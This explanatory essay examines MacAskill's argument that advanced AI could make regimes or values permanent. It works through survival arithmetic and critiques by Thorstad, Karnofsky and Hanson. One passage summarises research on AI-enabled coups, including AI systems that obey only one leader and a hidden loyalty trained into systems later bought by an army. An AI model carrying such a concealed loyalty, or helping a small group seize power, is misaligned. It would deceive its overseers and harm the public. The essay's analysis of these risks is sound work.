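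These cases are better evidence that rulers want permanence than that they achieve it. Mary died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth made England Protestant again. Pol Pot lost power after less than four years. The crusade destroyed the Cathars, but it did not keep France Catholic in every generation since.

Advanced AI could make permanence more attractive as well as more feasible. During an intelligence explosion, governments might fear weapons that anyone could make at home, or unusually persuasive new ideologies. Surveillance set up to stop these dangers would also help the people running it stay in power. Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason too, since someone who expected to live for a thousand years would gain far more from a plan to hold power that long than a seventy-year-old ruler does today.

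MacAskill also thinks that not fixing one's values might come to seem reckless. A liberal government that could rule out fascism forever might doubt it had the right to leave the danger open. This may be the most troubling of the incentives, because it would appeal to decent people as well as tyrants.

### How long a regime would last

If a regime has the same chance, *k*, of ending each year, it will last 1/*k* years on average. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 gives an average of a thousand years, and a chance of 1 in a million gives a million. The value of *k* has to cover every way the regime could end, including a peaceful decision by the people in charge to try something else.

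Nobody knows what *k* would be, and that uncertainty lengthens the expected duration. If *k* is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, the expected duration is the average of a thousand years and a billion years, or about 500 million years. Calculating it from the average risk, about 1 in 2,000, would give only 2,000 years. A small chance of extreme stability can therefore make the expected duration very long, even if most such regimes would end within a few thousand years.

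As long as *k* stays the same, every regime is certain to fall eventually. MacAskill argues that rulers could keep reducing *k*. A world government that was secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for another twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine raised their life expectancy faster than they aged.

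If each period carries a 5% chance of failure, for example, the chance of completing *n* periods is 0.95ⁿ. Together, the *n* periods last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years.

| Periods completed | Total time | Chance of lasting that long | Yearly risk during the latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 95% | 1 in 195 |
| 5 | 310 years | 77% | 1 in 3,100 |
| 10 | About 10,000 years | 60% | 1 in 100,000 |
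| 15 | About 330,000 years | 46% | 1 in 3 million |
| 20 | About 10 million years | 36% | 1 in 100 million |

A 36% chance of lasting ten million years is remarkable for a regime that starts with a 5% chance of collapsing in its first decade. But as the last column shows, to keep the risk at a constant 5% per period, the rulers have to halve the yearly risk from each period to the next, nineteen times in a row.

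Rulers also have to plan further ahead than their experience reaches. Each new period lasts ten years more than the regime's whole past, so by the twentieth, rulers with five million years of records have to be 95% sure that their regime will survive the next five million. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed in 1993 that if we know only how long something has lasted, we should give it an even chance of lasting as long again. If regimes had an even chance of surviving each period, about one in a million would complete all twenty.

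A single danger that the rulers couldn't reduce would also defeat them. If something outside their control, such as a rare flaw in all their computers, had a 1 in a million chance of ending the regime each year, its chance of lasting twenty periods would fall from 36% to about 1 in 100,000. The 5% figure holds only if preparation can keep making every serious threat rarer.

### The condition for lasting forever

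If a regime has a 5% risk of ending in every period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, the regime will eventually end, because its chance of surviving *n* periods, 0.95ⁿ, approaches zero as *n* grows. Its average duration is still infinite, because the periods lengthen faster than the chance of surviving them falls. A regime has some chance of never ending only if its risk per period shrinks fast enough for the sum of those risks to be finite.

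| Chance of failure in each period | Sum of the chances | Chance of lasting 20 periods | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | Infinite | 36% | Zero |
| 5%, then 5/2%, 5/3%, 5/4% and so on | Infinite | 83% | Zero |
| 5%, then a tenth lower each time | 50% | 64% | 60% |

MacAskill puts the same condition in terms of the risk at each moment. If *h*(*t*) is that risk when the regime is *t* years old, its chance of surviving to time *T* is

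e^(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*).

The regime can last forever only if the integral stays finite as *T* grows, which he says requires *h*(*t*) to fall faster than 1/*t*. With a constant 5% risk per doubling period, *h*(*t*) falls only as fast as 1/*t*. In the second regime in the table, *h*(*t*) falls slightly faster than that, but the integral still grows to infinity, so falling faster than 1/*t* is necessary but not sufficient.

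The second regime is nevertheless more likely than the third to last ten million years. The chance that a regime lasts forever is therefore a poor guide to its chance of lasting for the periods most people would care about. No physical regime could go through enough doublings for the last column to matter much.

MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity. He suggests that America's founders may have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and helps create AI-enforced institutions based on its liberal ideas. That stretches the concept, because the founders did not use each period of control to secure a longer one. Their constitution survived the Civil War but had failed to prevent it, and later generations changed much of its meaning.

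### Five things that have to go right

The arithmetic estimates how long a regime would last once it existed. The most direct route to one requires AGI to arrive, progress to speed up sharply, one power to become dominant, that power to want to make its values permanent, and nothing later to disrupt the regime. If each of these five steps had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the whole route would have a 59% chance, and at 50% each it would have about a 3% chance.

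So people who disagree only moderately about each premise can disagree greatly about the result. The product also leaves out other routes, such as a treaty between rivals or gradual changes in how people raise their children, and including them would increase the total.

**AGI.** Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. MacAskill's essay used figures from Metaculus, a prediction website, which in 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In July 2026, the site's forecast date for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later dates. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster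 with an excellent record, expected it in 2047.

Taken together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, while Metaculus gave about twice that for 2045. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

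Even the later dates leave half a century in which people could build AI-run institutions, so this is probably MacAskill's safest premise. A delay would still matter, because twenty more years would give governments time to pass laws and researchers time to find out whether AI systems can be made reliably loyal.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea behind such forecasts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and cites research showing that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also points to tasks such as chess, where steady gains have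 required exponentially more computing power.

Whether progress accelerates depends on which grows faster, the speed of research or the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose each improvement makes AI researchers twice as fast, and the first takes a year. If each further improvement needs three times as much work as the last, the next two will take eighteen months and twenty-seven months, and progress will slow. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the next two will take nine months and about seven, and all later improvements will come within four years of the start, unless something else stops them.

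Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, which might limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did nine-tenths of research a hundred times faster, but the remaining tenth consisted of experiments that took as long as before, research as a whole would be only about nine times faster.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI, is some evidence against Thorstad's argument. But a single doubling of speed is far less than an explosion, and software is the field where AI has to wait least for experiments. Thorstad's argument is strong against expecting an explosion by default but weaker against lock-in, because a regime could also entrench itself over eighty years of ordinary progress. Slower growth would mainly make it harder for anyone to gain power before others noticed.

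### Whether one power would win

Even some people who take lock-in seriously regard this part of the argument as unfinished. Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he called his own earlier discussion of this part "pretty hand-wavy".

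Karnofsky thinks that technology could remove most of the reasons why societies have changed, including death, natural disasters and the inability of governments to see what is going on. The exception is competition, since a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside. He gives three ways in which that might end:

- The first country or company to develop sufficiently advanced AI could gain an overwhelming lead.
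- The main powers could divide up the galaxy and agree to leave one another alone.
- Settlements in space could prove easier to defend than to attack.

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends heavily on the speed of progress. If the abilities of AI systems double every year, a company that is three months ahead has systems about 19% better than its rival's. If they double every month, its systems are eight times better, and if they double every week, about 8,000 times better. MacAskill can therefore expect a small lead to become decisive, even though leading AI companies are now only months apart. This calculation holds only if the rival can't shrink the lead by stealing the leader's model or copying its methods.

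Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. MacAskill classes them as defence-dominant, because even a much stronger country does not want to be hit by them. A country that was far ahead in AI would therefore need to neutralise its rivals' arsenals before it could give those rivals orders. MacAskill expects a stalemate in space, and a similar stalemate on Earth could prevent anyone from dominating the planet.

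Power could also become concentrated within one country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize a state without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. A head of government might replace those people with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later bought. This seems more feasible than conquering the world, and whoever seized a country this way could make its institutions permanent without ruling any other country.

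Power could also become concentrated without a coup. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems with a lot of discretion, and that a handful of companies now decide how the systems use that discretion. If most people followed advice from two or three models, small choices by the models' developers could influence a whole society. The companies have competitors and can be regulated, so this is more a way lock-in could happen than an example of it.

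Lock-in may not require a dominant power. Two rivals could build all their military and police AI systems to obey the same treaty, if each could check the other's systems. MacAskill thinks both might want this because it would spare them the losses of a war. But nobody can yet inspect an AI system's goals reliably enough for such checks, and a twenty-year treaty would be easier to accept than a permanent one.

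### If competition never ends

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that any power will escape competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that only one of the book's scenarios seems capable of producing a permanent ruler. In that scenario, a single AI system suddenly outgrows everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He also expects any ruler of the Earth to meet competing alien civilisations in about a billion years, so he does not think control could last forever.

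The point about aliens is correct if they exist, but it gives little comfort, because a billion years is more than three thousand times as long as our species has existed.

His main objection is more serious, but endless competition could also fix the future. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings gradually outcompete and replace all others. That outcome would be a kind of lock-in because it would be predictable, even though no one had chosen it. It would also be hard to influence, because much the same values would win no matter who was ahead in 2050. The important choice this century would be whether to let that competition begin.

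Karnofsky contrasts this with a world in which governments fix whatever they like, and with one that stays truly unpredictable. He argues that if all three are possible and this century determines which one we get, the century matters enormously, even if we get the unpredictable world.

The broader claim in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* doesn't depend on lock-in. It is that if AI replaces humans as the main force in world events, people will have had only one chance to influence the handover, however much things change afterwards. The piece gives this claim at least an even chance of being true if AI that can automate science arrives this century. The version about the whole galaxy does depend on civilisations with locked-in values. So even if critics of lock-in are right, AI could still change humanity's path.

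### Decay from within

Hanson also objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that living forever does not keep anyone's values the same. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last for centuries, he writes, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". A reader added that firms age much like bodies, when their founders leave and the people who remain become arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent.

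A program from 1995 may fail today, even with every bit intact, because the machines and other programs around it have changed. Error correction, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on to preserve goals, would not prevent this kind of failure. An institution could avoid it only by controlling its surroundings as well as itself.

MacAskill answers that the surroundings will stop changing at technological maturity, and that discoveries should become rarer well before then. Advanced AI should also help rulers foresee trouble and avoid mistakes. This is reasonable for the very long run, but the regime would first have to survive what would probably be the fastest period of change in history, with AI systems that were themselves new.

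Hanson's examples are also an imperfect guide to AI systems. Firms and nations drift partly because new people keep joining them, and their members, unlike AI systems, can't be restored from a backup. His evidence shows that long-lived organisations have not kept their values so far, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects future ones to do so, but it doesn't show that this is impossible.

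### Whether people would keep their options open

A dominant power might choose not to make anything permanent. Most elected governments today don't try to make their policies permanent, and a leader with absolute power might hand it back or spend years thinking before deciding what to do with it. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could do either, but says a dictator may well want to hold on to power indefinitely. He also thinks dictators would be less likely to reflect for long, because they never have to listen to anyone who disagrees.

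Karnofsky adds that those who want permanence have an advantage over time, because an open society can close at any moment and may never reopen. If an open society had a 1% chance of closing for good each decade, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so within five hundred years. People would therefore have to keep options open in every generation.

The same process might work in a better direction. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), also by MacAskill, proposes that the country leading in AI could stop frontier development for a month. After the month, its leaders might see that they needed more time and extend the pause, then extend it again. A group that would never agree to think for a century might end up doing so in steps. If each pause were twice as long as the last and had a 95% chance of holding, twelve in a row would last 341 years, and the chance of completing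 all twelve would be 54%.

Rivalry makes the first few steps the hardest. A country with a three-month lead could pause for one month and then for two before its lead was gone. The third pause, of four months, would require its rivals to pause too. Anthropic's extendable delay to its next model has the same structure on a small scale.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* suggests a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people would work out what a good society looks like before doing anything irreversible. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that any authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could also impose its own values, so such plans could cause the lock-in they are meant to prevent. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, since people would have to lock in some institutions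 to stop others from locking in everything.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Hanson's objection that such a period, with centuries of no change, would itself transform society, including what people think about change. A reader replied that most of human history was very static compared with the time since the industrial revolution, and that large political movements still aim to slow or reverse change. If the reader is right, people might find a long pause easier to live with than Hanson expects, and might not want it to end.
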